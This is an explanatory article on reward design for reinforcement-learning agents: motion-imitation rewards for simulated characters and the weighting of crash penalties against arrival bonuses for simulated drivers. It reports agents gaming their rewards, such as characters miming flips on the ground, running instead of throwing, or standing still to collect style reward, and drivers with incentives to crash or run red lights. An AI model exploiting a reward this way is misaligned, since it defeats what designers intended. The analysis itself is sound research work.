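Suppose the recorded kick passes 40 centimetres from the target, and the character can hit the target by moving its foot 20 centimetres off the recorded path. When the foot is furthest off the path, the term for hands and feet falls from 1 to 0.20, which lowers the total reward by 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.80, or about 0.08. If the leg is 80 centimetres long and only the hip angle changes, the hip is off by a quarter of a radian, and the pose term lowers the reward by another 0.05. The velocity term lowers it slightly more, bringing the loss to about 0.15 per step. If the foot is off its path for ten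 steps, the character loses at most 1.5.

The clip lasts 1.28 seconds, or 38 steps, so if the hit comes halfway through, 19 steps remain. After a miss, the foot is soon a metre from the target, where the task reward is only 0.02. A hit therefore adds almost 0.3 per step for most of the remaining steps, or about 5 in total. That clearly makes it worthwhile to change the kick in order to hit the target, but not to give up the kick altogether, because the character would risk 0.7 per step to gain at most 0.3.

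Peng and colleagues also trained characters with only one of the two rewards. The table shows how often each character hit the target.

| Reward | Spin kick | Baseball pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and task | 99% | 75% |
| Imitation only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |

In the kicking task, the recording seems to have helped the character find the target, since a spin kick already brings the foot to about the right height. In the throwing task, imitation lowered the success rate. Without imitation, the character ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. The task reward depends only on how close the ball gets to the target, so running earned as much as throwing.

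### Miming on the ground and hopping instead of flipping

The reward alone was not enough to teach the difficult motions, so Peng and colleagues also used two training rules. The first, early termination, ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns nothing more. Every term in the reward is positive, so falling always loses reward, whereas the energy-penalised robot could gain by ending an episode early. The second rule starts each episode at a random moment of the clip, with the body already in the recorded pose, even if that pose is upside down in mid-air.

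The table gives the average return with and without these rules, as a share of the highest possible return.

| Motion | Both rules | No random starts | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spin kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Without early termination, characters could fall over and mime a motion, such as a flip, while lying on the ground. The pose and velocity terms make up three quarters of the imitation reward, and they compare joint rotations, not body height, so a character on the floor can still earn part of the reward. It would earn about twice as much by doing the flip properly, so the behavior is a sign of stalled training rather than an exploit of the reward. Early termination helps because a character earns nothing more after it falls.

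Without random starts, the character never learned the backflip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, but its return was only 0.06 lower than that of a character trained with both rules. The clip also shows the actor on the ground before and after the flip, and a hop can match those parts fairly well.

According to Peng and colleagues, the character didn't discover the flip because jumping led to a fall and a lower return until it could land. Episodes that start in mid-air let it practise landing before it has learned to take off. Most of these figures come from a single training run, though the researchers saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs.

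### A network that judges the motion

Tracking ties the character to the timing of one clip. After a push, for example, it cannot slow down to recover, because the clip keeps playing. Combining clips is also difficult. Peng and colleagues rewarded the character for matching whichever clip was closest. This worked for similar walks and turns, but with a sideflip and a frontflip the character could end up imitating only some of the clips.

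*AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) replaced the tracking formula with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish recorded motion from the character's own. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017) had already used a discriminator to avoid defining similarity by hand, but its characters moved less convincingly.

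The discriminator receives two successive moments of motion. For each, it gets the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. It gets no information about the task or about which clip the character should follow. Training repeats these steps:

1. The character attempts the task with its current policy.
2. The discriminator gives each pair of successive moments a score $D$.
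3. The algorithm converts the score into a style reward, $\max(0,\ 1 - 0.25(D-1)^2)$, and adds it to the task reward, with a weight of 0.5 on each.
4. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of recorded and simulated pairs. Its target is a score of 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for simulated ones.
5. The policy trains on the combined reward.

The character earns a style reward of 1 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 0, and nothing for a score of −1. As the character improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences between its motion and the recordings, so the reward function changes throughout training. If the two became indistinguishable, the best possible discriminator would score all motion 0, and the character would earn 0.75 per step.

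This method removes the four tracking terms and their eight numbers, and nobody has to choose a clip for each situation. Peng and colleagues gave one character 56 clips of walking, jogging and running by eight people. It was rewarded for moving at a commanded speed, and it walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5. Another character had separate clips of walking and punching, and learned to walk up to a target and punch it.

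The designer still chooses how heavily to weight style relative to the task, and which features of the motion the discriminator receives. Training also needs a gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator's score from changing too steeply around recorded motion. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated strongly and the final motions had visible flaws.

The choice of recordings also affects how well the character does the task. With all 56 clips, the character that had to match a commanded speed earned 90% of the highest possible task return. With only walking clips it earned 46%, because it never ran, even when the command was 5 metres per second. With only running clips it earned 63%, because it could not go slowly enough.

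### Motions that pass without being right

The discriminator is a proxy for human-likeness, and characters learned motions that scored well but weren't what the designers wanted. When Peng and colleagues removed joint velocities from its input, a character that was supposed to roll lay on the ground and held a pose. Two nearly identical poses in a row may have been hard to distinguish from a slow moment in a real roll. The velocities make the difference obvious, and adding them back reduced the problem.

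Another character was supposed to do a frontflip but shuffled forwards to avoid falling. A designer who uses tracking can end an episode when the character's pose is too far from the clip's. But *AMP* does not match the character to a particular moment in the clip, so there is no pose to compare with.

A discriminator can also lead a character to use only a few of the recorded motions, a problem called mode collapse. In theory, the reward discourages this. Suppose a motion makes up a share $p$ of the recordings and a share $q$ of the character's behaviour. The score that minimises the discriminator's error is then

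$$D = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

A motion that the character uses three times as often as the actors did gets a score of −0.5 and a style reward of 0.44. A motion that it uses half as often as they did gets a score of 0.33 and a style reward of 0.89. The character should therefore earn more reward by using neglected motions more often. But it has to learn them first, and a clumsy early attempt earns little because it looks unlike any recording. This may be why Peng and colleagues still saw characters imitate a small subset of a large dataset, even when other motions would have suited the task better.

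The discriminator is also less accurate than tracking. Peng and colleagues measured how far the joints were from their recorded positions, after correcting for differences in timing. For walking, the average error was 3.0 centimetres with the discriminator and 1.8 with tracking. The errors were 7.5 and 2.8 centimetres for running, and 15.0 and 7.6 for the backflip. Tracking was more accurate for 18 of the 20 motions.

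### Sports with and without human data

*SMPLOlympics* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how human data affects performance in sports by comparing three kinds of training. The first used only a task reward, such as the length of a jump. The second added a discriminator, with the two terms again weighted 0.5 each. The third used human data outside the reward, through PULSE, a controller that has already learned a wide range of movements from motion capture. The policy chooses among these movements instead of setting each joint directly.

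The table gives the success rate and the average result in four athletics events. The high jump column is for a bar at 1.5 metres.

| Training | Long jump | High jump | Hurdles | Javelin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 54%, 19.4 m | 100%, 4.1 m | 58%, 11.2 s | 100%, 44.5 m |
| With discriminator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3%, 2.0 m |
| With PULSE | 100%, 5.1 m | 100%, 2.0 m | 100%, 17.8 s | 100%, 9.6 m |
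| Human world record | 8.95 m | 2.45 m | 12.8 s | 104.8 m |

The characters with only a task reward jumped more than twice as far as any person has, and moved in ways no person would. PULSE produced human-like movement and reasonable results. In the high jump, its character went over the bar backwards, as human high jumpers do, though nothing in the reward encouraged this.

The characters with a discriminator failed almost completely. In the long jump they often walked slowly to the line and did not jump, and in the hurdles race they stopped before the first hurdle. The recordings used to train the discriminator contained only ordinary locomotion, because Luo and colleagues could not extract usable motion from videos of these events. Luo and colleagues explain that when a task is too hard, the policy earns the style reward through simple motions, such as standing still.

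Stopping at the hurdles may have been the better policy. The task reward is 1 per metre of progress, so the character earns 9.14 for covering the 9.14 metres between hurdles, whatever its speed. If the style reward follows the formula in *AMP*, a character that stands still convincingly earns up to 1 per step, and it could lose all of that during a leap unlike anything in the recordings. At 30 steps per second, a leap is worthwhile only if the discriminator rejects less than about 0.3 seconds of it.

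The long jump is different, because each metre jumped earns a reward of 30. A character that runs up at 5 metres per second reaches the line after 120 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.5, a five-metre jump is worth about 22 at the start of the run-up, while the later style rewards the character gives up if the episode ends on landing are worth at most 15. Jumping is therefore the better policy, so a failure to jump looks like stalled training. A character that walks to the line at 1 metre per second takes 600 steps, which reduces the discounted value of the same jump to about 0.2. It therefore has almost no incentive to plan for the jump when it sets off.

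The discriminator was more useful when the recordings were of the sport being simulated. Luo and colleagues reconstructed movements from videos of golf, tennis, table tennis and football. In golf, the character with only a task reward never hit the ball, while the one with a discriminator hit it every time.

In tennis, the discriminator raised the average number of hits from 2.8 to 4.0, but the ball landed 5.3 metres from the target on average, compared with 1.9 without it. Luo and colleagues point out that a longer rally brings more style reward, whether or not the shots are accurate. The task reward did little to correct this. After a hit, it is $1 + e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance in metres between the target and the predicted landing point, so a miss of two metres earns 1.02 and a miss of five earns 1.00. The character also moved naturally between shots but unnaturally at the moment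 of contact, when the task reward depended on its movement.

In penalty kicks, PULSE alone scored in 77% of attempts, but adding the discriminator lowered this to 28%. The recordings also contained running and dribbling, which were easier to imitate than a kick. Luo and colleagues concluded that the clips must show only the required movement, such as a swing, or the style reward can outweigh the task reward. In table tennis, where the videos showed the right strokes, adding the discriminator to PULSE raised the average number of hits from 0.7 to 1.8.

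### Learning how much each error counts

Since 2025, researchers have tried to combine the precision of tracking with a learned reward. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) return to training characters to follow a clip moment by moment, but use a discriminator to weight each error.

At every step, the method subtracts the character's pose and velocities from those in the clip. The result is a list of errors, $\Delta$, for the position and rotation of the body and of each joint, and for how fast they change. The discriminator learns to give a high score to a list of zeros, which represents perfect tracking, and low scores to the character's actual errors. The list of zeros is the only positive example it ever receives. Its score $D$ lies between 0 and 1, and the character earns

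$$r = -\log\bigl(1 - D(\Delta)\bigr)$$

A score of 0.1 earns about 0.1, a score of 0.5 earns 0.7, and a score of 0.9 earns 2.3.

If the character already moves its arms correctly but puts its left foot down late, the foot's timing is what most clearly distinguishes its errors from a list of zeros. The discriminator learns to lower the score mainly for that error, so the character gains most by correcting it. As the foot improves, other errors become more important. With fixed weights, the designer would have to anticipate, for every motion, which errors will be hard to correct.

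This works only if the discriminator's score changes gradually. A discriminator could classify every input correctly by giving 1 to a list of zeros and 0 to everything else, but the character would then earn nothing for reducing an error from 20 centimetres to 10. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a gradient penalty. *AMP* applies the penalty around recorded motion, while their method applies it around the character's own errors, where the policy needs guidance.

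Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid and a simulated robot, with single clips and with datasets that included more than an hour of sprinting, fighting, dancing and other motion. They report quality comparable to the best tracking methods, and say on their project page that the method greatly reduces the number of settings that need careful adjustment. The main gain is therefore less tuning rather than greater accuracy. The designer must still choose the strength of the gradient penalty and the list of features, and the character again needs a clip to follow at every moment.

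The method also suits tracking errors better than effort terms. Tracking errors can in principle all reach zero together, so the discriminator only influences which ones the character corrects first and how it compromises when its body cannot match the actor's. Effort reaches zero only if the body stops using its muscles. If a designer added an effort term, no way of walking could bring every term to zero, and the discriminator would set a balance between effort and tracking that nobody had chosen.

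Other groups have adopted the method to avoid tuning. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) uses it to train a full muscle-driven body, where a designer would otherwise have to balance errors across many joints and body parts. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses it for humanoids that run, jump, fight and dance. The method also helps there because the training algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in the motion would change the reward.

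Researchers have also tried to make the learned reward more reliable for characters that should adopt a style without following a clip. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a common failure in which the discriminator easily classifies all of the character's motion as simulated. Every attempt then gets nearly the same low score, which gives the policy too little information about which attempts were better. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) avoids training the policy against a discriminator. It learns smooth reward functions from the recordings alone, and these functions stay fixed as the policy changes. The resulting motions are comparable to those from *AMP*, so here too the claimed gain is more in stability than in realism.

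*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) keeps the discriminator but builds it from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, because earlier work had found that this made the reward more robust and less tied to the exact recordings. *ADP* (2026) gives the discriminator a longer window of motion instead of two successive moments, which could make problems like the motionless roll easier to recognise. But the designer still has to set the scale of this reward relative to the others.

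The choice of recordings also matters. *Booster Lab* (2026) still trains humanoid robots with adversarial motion priors, but focuses on data selection. It combines human demonstrations with motions that robots have performed in simulation, and curates both before training.

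## How driving rewards weigh a crash against arriving

Most rewards for simulated drivers include a bonus for arriving and a penalty for crashing. The ratio between the two determines how much crash risk the agent should accept to arrive, though designers rarely state this level of risk.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) uses a reward simple enough to show the calculation. Its simulated drivers are meant to serve as the surrounding traffic in tests of self-driving cars. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each scene lasts nine seconds (91 steps), and each simulated car has to reach the point where the recorded car ended up. One policy controls all the cars, so they learn by self-play.

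| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Coming within two metres of the goal | +1 |
| Colliding with another car | −0.75 |
| Leaving the road or touching its edge | −0.75 |

A car disappears when it reaches its goal. After a collision it continues, so it can still earn the bonus, but it can also incur more penalties.

### Reading the exchange rate

Without discounting, a car earns 1 by arriving safely, 0 by standing still, and 0.25 by arriving after one collision. If it can arrive only by hitting another car, it earns more by hitting that car than by standing still. Arriving after two collisions would earn −0.5, which is worse than standing still.

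Usually the car faces a risk of a collision, not a certain one. Suppose a manoeuvre raises the probability of arriving by $\Delta p$ and the expected number of collisions by $\Delta c$. It increases the expected reward if

$$\Delta p > 0.75\,\Delta c$$

For example, a car that waits for a gap in traffic might have a 70% chance of arriving in time, while a car that pushes in always arrives. Pushing in raises the probability of arriving by 0.3, so it is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 0.4 expected collisions.

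This assumes that each collision counts once. Cornelisse and colleagues describe a penalty for each collision, but their formula could also apply it at every step in which two cars overlap. In that case, the penalty for a contact lasting two steps, or a fifth of a second, would outweigh the bonus.

### Ending the episode at a crash

If a crash ends the episode, the car loses the bonus as well as 0.75. A car that pushes in then earns 1 if it avoids a crash and −0.75 if it doesn't, which averages $1 - 1.75q$ for a crash probability of $q$. Pushing in is better than waiting, which earns 0.7 on average, only if $q$ is below 17%. With the same weights, the limit is 40% if the episode continues after a crash.

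In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), a collision ends a car's run if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5, because a collision also ends a real drive.

Ending the episode after a crash can backfire if the reward is negative at most steps. A car with no way to reach its goal could gain by crashing, because that stops the negative rewards, just as the energy-penalised robot could gain by falling. In its documentation for the driving simulator highway-env, Farama gives this as the reason for forbidding negative rewards, except in the parking task. The simulated drivers in Cornelisse and colleagues' work have no such incentive, because standing still earns zero.

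### Discounting the crash and the bonus

Cornelisse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a bonus at the end of the nine seconds is worth only 0.40 at the start. A car that collides immediately and arrives at the last moment gets −0.75 + 0.40 = −0.35, so it would do better to stand still. A collision is worthwhile only if the car arrives within 28 steps, or 2.8 seconds, of colliding. Discounting therefore discourages collisions early in a long drive, but not those shortly before the goal.

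Discounting also rewards hurrying, as it did for the pedestrian on the square. Arriving after four seconds instead of five raises the discounted bonus from 0.605 to 0.669. If the quicker route carries a risk of a collision after two seconds, the car should accept a risk of up to about 10% to save that second. If a crash ended the episode, the limit would be about 5%.

### The indifference point

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use this kind of calculation to check whether a reward makes sense. They compare three outcomes: a successful trip, a crash, and a car that stays parked. Most people would rank them in the order success, parked, crash. The indifference point is the crash probability at which the reward makes driving exactly as good as staying parked. If a successful trip earns $B$, a crash loses $C$ and prevents arrival, and parking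 earns zero, this probability is

$$q = \frac{B}{B + C}$$

With a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.75 for crashing, driving has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the crash probability is below 57%. A car maximising this reward should therefore set off even if it crashes on half its trips.

The indifference point is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. They also check whether the reward ranks outcomes as people do, whether shaping changes which policy is best, and whether the agent can exploit a loophole. Another check is whether the designers found the weights by trial and error, since weights tuned for one learning algorithm may not suit another. When they applied the checks to driving rewards published at leading venues, they found flaws in nearly all of them.

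Two reward functions from 2025 still treat crashes very leniently, with penalties smaller than the reward for arriving. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

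| Type of crash | Bonus | Penalty | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Hitting a vehicle in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist in the same reward | 25 | 15 | 63% |

The second reward subtracts 15 for driving off the road, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. These percentages leave out the terms that apply at every step, which can raise or lower them. The first reward, for example, gives a car up to 2 per step for staying near its reference path, even if it isn't moving, but subtracts the squared distance to the destination. A training method can also limit risk separately from the reward, so a car trained on a reward with a high indifference point may still drive safely.

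### Comparing the weights with human crash rates

Expressing the indifference point as distance per crash allows a comparison with human driving. A car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour covers 90 metres in a nine-second scene. Under the original rule, where cars continue after a collision, a car that always arrives scores higher than a parked one until it averages 1.33 collisions per scene, or one every 68 metres.

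Cornelisse and colleagues cite human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of more difficult driving in San Francisco. For collision penalties and arrival bonuses to cancel out at one collision per 24,800 kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 275,000 times the bonus for a 90-metre scene.

That figure should not be taken as the correct weight, because human crash rates show only a level of risk that people accept, and people might still drive if the risk were somewhat higher. But hardly anyone would accept a collision every 68 metres, so the published weights cannot represent how bad people think a crash is.

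### How the simulated drivers performed

Despite these weights, the trained cars rarely crashed. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, Cornelisse and colleagues tested them on 10,000 new scenes. On average, 99.81% of the cars in a scene reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. At least one car failed in about 9% of the scenes.

Many cars start right next to their goals, which improves these averages. Among cars in the training scenes that had to drive more than two metres, 99.4% arrived, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. The researchers estimate one crash every 30 minutes, or roughly every 10 kilometres. The 30-minute estimate matches a 0.5% collision rate over nine seconds. Counting cars that left the road as crashes would reduce it to about 14 minutes.

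That is still about 2,500 times the San Francisco crash rate, although the simulation counts any contact between two cars as a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their cars collide or leave the road about a quarter as often as leading models that imitate recorded drivers. An earlier version of the paper claimed at least a fifteenfold reduction, but it compared the cars with models that failed more often than these.

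The cars collided far less often than 1.33 times per scene, the rate at which the penalties would cancel the reward for arriving, probably mainly because a safe route was usually available. A human driver had reached each goal within nine seconds, almost certainly without a collision. A simulated car that can do the same earns 1 for arriving safely and 0.25 for arriving after a collision. Arriving safely would still be the better option if the penalty were raised from 0.75 to 75. The size of the penalty relative to the reward for arriving matters only when the car has to give up something, such as time or a chance of arriving, to avoid a crash.

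Self-play also helps, because the other cars lose reward in a collision too and learn to avoid it. Wang and colleagues' crossing agent faced traffic that never gave way, and vehicles hit it far more often even though its collision penalty was three times its bonus. The two simulations differ in many ways, but the comparison shows that the ratio of the weights alone does not predict the crash rate.

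### Where the exchange rate may show

Some goals are so far away that a car can barely reach them in nine seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars collided and left the road more often in these scenes, because they tried to squeeze past other cars and through narrow lanes.

Under these weights, if the car is certain to miss the goal by waiting and certain to reach it by pushing through, then pushing through gets a higher reward. This holds even with one certain collision, provided that the car arrives within 2.8 seconds afterwards. A human driver would arrive late instead, but there is no reward for arriving after the time limit.

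The evidence is not conclusive, because scenes with little time to spare are also harder to drive through. Cornelisse and colleagues report results for only one set of weights. Training the same cars with several collision penalties and comparing them in these scenes would show how many of the crashes come from how the reward weighs a collision against arriving.

Other failures come from too little training on rare situations. In 13 scenes, the researchers moved the goals behind the cars, where goals rarely appear in the recordings. The share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% collided. After 15 more minutes of training on those scenes, every car reached its goal, so the reward weights had not caused the failures.

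### The argument that weights only serve learning

A designer could reply that the weights are only a means of training a good driver, and that nobody meant −0.75 to measure how bad a crash is. Early training supports this. Suppose an untrained car moves at random, collides once in 60% of scenes and reaches its goal in 5%. Its average reward is 0.05 − 0.45 = −0.40, so it can improve by standing still. With a penalty of 75, the average would be about −45, and the car would have a much stronger incentive to stop.

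Cornelisse and colleagues warn that cars can freeze in this way, like the pedestrians that stood still to save energy. They recommend making the cars try a wide enough range of actions early in training. *DriveMind* reports a similar problem with a richer reward, whose large safety penalties made the driving comfortable but overly cautious.

Cornelisse and colleagues also describe an alternative with no collision penalty, in which a car disappears when it crashes. Crashing and parking both earn zero, so under the indifference test driving is worthwhile at any crash risk below 100%. This reward can still teach a car to avoid crashes, because a car that crashes can no longer earn the bonus, which makes a safe route the best choice where one exists.

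A lenient indifference point need not lead to reckless driving. But when a car has to choose between missing its goal and risking a crash, the weights determine which choice earns more, whatever the designer's reasons for setting them, and better training makes the car follow them more closely. If a small crash penalty is needed only at the start of training, the designer can raise it once the car has learned to drive, as the walking simulations did with their effort weight.

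Designers can also discourage crashes without giving them a very large penalty weight. *CaRL* (2025) uses progress along the route as its only source of reward. Lesser violations such as speeding scale down that reward, while a collision ends the episode. An agent that crashes therefore loses the reward for the rest of the route, which is half the total at the midpoint but almost nothing just before the destination.

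*CaRL* also gives some support to the argument about learning. Earlier designers had added many terms because simple rewards gave the agent too little guidance in traffic. When the researchers increased the number of samples in each training update from 256 to 1,024, the simple reward began to outperform a complex one. Some of the extra terms may therefore have compensated for a limitation of training.

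In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a crash brings a penalty and cancels the reward for progress. The method scores driving in segments of 32 steps, or 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or goes more than half a metre outside the drivable area, the return for the whole segment is −5, and no later reward counts. If perfect progress earns 1 per step, the return for a safe segment is about 27.5. If the method only subtracted 5 for a crash, a car that crashed near the end of such a segment would still score more than 20.

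Even this reward is lenient on crashes by the indifference test. Over a single segment, if the crash risk is below about 85%, driving at full progress is better than standing still. Losing later rewards makes a crash worse, but only if the car would otherwise have made progress in later segments.

### Checking a reward against people's rankings

Since 2025, researchers have developed a more general check that does not depend on a parked car. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward ranks possible behaviours in the order people prefer. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses it both to tune rewards by hand and to learn them. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

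$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

Suppose a person ranks four outcomes for a simulated car, from best to worst: arriving safely, staying parked, arriving after a collision, and colliding without arriving. Without discounting, Cornelisse and colleagues' reward function assigns these outcomes 1, 0, 0.25 and −0.75, respectively. It ranks five of the six pairs in the same order as the person but places arriving after a collision above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

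With a discount factor of 0.99, the result depends on when the collision happens. If the car collides at the start and still arrives at the end, the outcome is worth −0.35 and the coefficient rises to 1. If it collides one second before arriving, the coefficient stays at 0.67. A check that includes only early collisions would miss the problem.

The 2025 version can also compare distributions of outcomes, such as staying parked and driving with a 10% risk of a crash. This matters because a reward can rank success, parking and a crash correctly and still encourage far too much risk. If a crash ends the episode, a bonus of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.75 for a crash rank the three outcomes correctly, but the drive with a 10% crash risk earns 0.825 on average, while staying parked earns nothing.

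## Simulated drivers with many reward terms and randomised weights

Cornelisse and colleagues use a reward with three terms and give every car the same weights. Real traffic includes cautious drivers, hurried drivers and a few who run red lights. A car trained only with copies of itself that have the same weights may not cope with such varied drivers. Reward conditioning, which Panayiotou and colleagues used to give pedestrians different personalities, can produce this mix from a single policy.

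The largest test of this idea comes from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator that runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. One network controls all of them, from pedestrians to trucks, and learns by self-play without any human driving data. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a computer with eight graphics processors.

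### Gigaflow's ten terms

Each driver has a final goal and up to three waypoints. The reward has ten terms, most with a weight $\alpha$ that differs between drivers. In the table, $v$ is the speed in metres per second.

| Term | Amount | Range of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 at each waypoint, and at the final goal if the car is slower than 3 m/s | fixed |
| Collision | $-(\alpha + 0.1v)$ | 0 to 3 |
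| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | $-\alpha$ per step for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | see below | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
| Lane centre | about $-\alpha$ per second for each metre off the preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward motion | +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | fixed |
| Reversing | $-\alpha$ per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | $-\alpha$ for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
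| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when standing still | fixed |

The forward-motion term is meant to guide the car, but it could in principle reward endless driving, just as the bicycle was rewarded for riding in circles. However, a car would have to drive for 400 seconds to earn as much from this term as it earns at one waypoint, so it would gain little by circling.

The comfort term limits acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, both along the road and sideways, and jerk to 5 metres per second cubed. The policy controls jerk directly, and its only option above the limit is emergency braking, at 15. A single 0.3-second step of emergency braking also brings deceleration to 4.5, which exceeds the acceleration limit. Stopping from 10 metres per second this way takes about eight steps and incurs a penalty of about 0.9 at the highest comfort weight. If a driver with that comfort weight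 has a collision weight of zero, its penalty for hitting something at that speed is 1, so it has hardly any reason to brake hard. In their long safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the comfort weight to 0.05 and the collision weight to 3, which makes the penalty about 0.45 for the same stop and 4 for the collision.

The lane-direction term depends on the angle $\theta$ between the car and the lane, and has a second random weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

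$$r = \alpha\,\Delta t\left(\min(\cos\theta,\,0) + \beta\min(v\cos\theta,\,0) + 0.0025\left(1 - \frac{|\theta|}{\pi/2}\right)\right)$$

A car earns a tiny bonus for driving along its lane and loses about $\alpha(1 + \beta v)$ per second for driving straight against the traffic. At a speed $v$ of 10 metres per second, the penalty is 0.275 per second with the highest weights and 0.00025 with the lowest, a ratio of more than a thousand. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose this wide range so that ordinary drivers would occasionally meet a car coming the wrong way.

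None of the ten terms penalises speeding. Instead, the simulator caps each car's speed, at a random value around 20 metres per second.

### What the random weights do

The policy observes the weights of the driver it controls, but not other drivers' weights or goals. The driver ahead may have a large weight on red lights or a weight of zero, so the policy has to learn to drive safely near both kinds of driver.

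Random weights alone did not produce enough bad drivers, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also blinded up to 5% of the agents to other vehicles at times and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They left these agents' experience out of the training data, so the policy learned to deal with such behaviour without copying it.

To find out which weights matter most, they drew 200 random sets, had the trained policy drive the same scenes with each, and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close the car has to come to a waypoint. The weights on lane centre, comfort and lane direction came next. With a high lane-centre weight, the car stayed in its lane even when changing would have saved time. With a low comfort weight, it took sharper turns, and with a low lane-direction weight, it made a U-turn to reach a goal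 behind it.

The collision weight is not among the six most influential settings. This fits the earlier argument about crashes and arriving, that in most scenes a safe route exists and a driver takes it whether the penalty for a collision is 1 or 4.

### Why the red lights are short

The penalty for crossing a red light deters a driver only if it exceeds what the driver loses by waiting, which delays all its later rewards. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so waiting ten seconds reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, and waiting a minute reduces it by 18%. A driver with four goals still ahead loses at most 0.13 by waiting ten seconds and 0.73 by waiting a minute. Since the red-light weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1, up to 73% of drivers could gain by running one-minute lights, and up to 13% by running ten-second lights.

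Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds for this reason. They report that the trained policy also waits at the much longer red lights that occasionally appear in tests. They prevented an exploit by changing the environment, as Wang and colleagues did with their crossing pedestrian.

They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars to make drivers more patient. That probably had little effect, because the penalty adds up to only 0.009 over a six-minute episode.

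### Benchmark results and the claim of realism

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three driving benchmarks without training it on any of them. On nuPlan, which uses recorded scenes from four cities, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. On three sets of routes in the CARLA simulator, it scored between 92 and 99, against 83 to 92 for the best earlier driver in the same test setup. On Waymax, which is based on the Waymo recordings, it scored 99.2 against 94.3, though the researchers had to define the overall score themselves.

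These benchmarks also weight driving behaviours differently. Running a red light in CARLA lowers the score almost as much as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan has no red-light penalty and rewards progress. Even so, one policy did well on both.

In self-play with safe weights for every driver, the simulated cars covered more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. That is more than three times as far as people in the United States drive per police-reported crash. But the simulated cars averaged only about 20 kilometres per hour and encountered only copies of the same safe driver. For this test, the researchers also removed the noise from the vehicles' controls and made every car appear 10 centimetres larger on each side than it was.

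Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also call the driving realistic when compared with human driving. The policy scored 0.62 on Waymo's realism metric, better than several models trained on human data. However, recorded human drivers score 0.72 and cars that never move score 0.50, so the result is respectable but doesn't show that the cars drive like people.

### The same design on the streets of Tartu

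Sisask et al. at the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow's design, aiming to eventually drive a real car in their city. They trained on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode places 32 drivers in an area 200 metres square for 20 to 40 seconds. Each driver has up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

Most weights are again random, and the policy observes them. For testing, Sisask et al. set every weight to the highest value used in training, with these results:

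| Event | Reward | In waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | 1 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road border at 10 m/s | −2 | 8 |
| Crossing a red stop line | −1 | 4 |
| One second against the direction of the lane | −0.25 | 1 |
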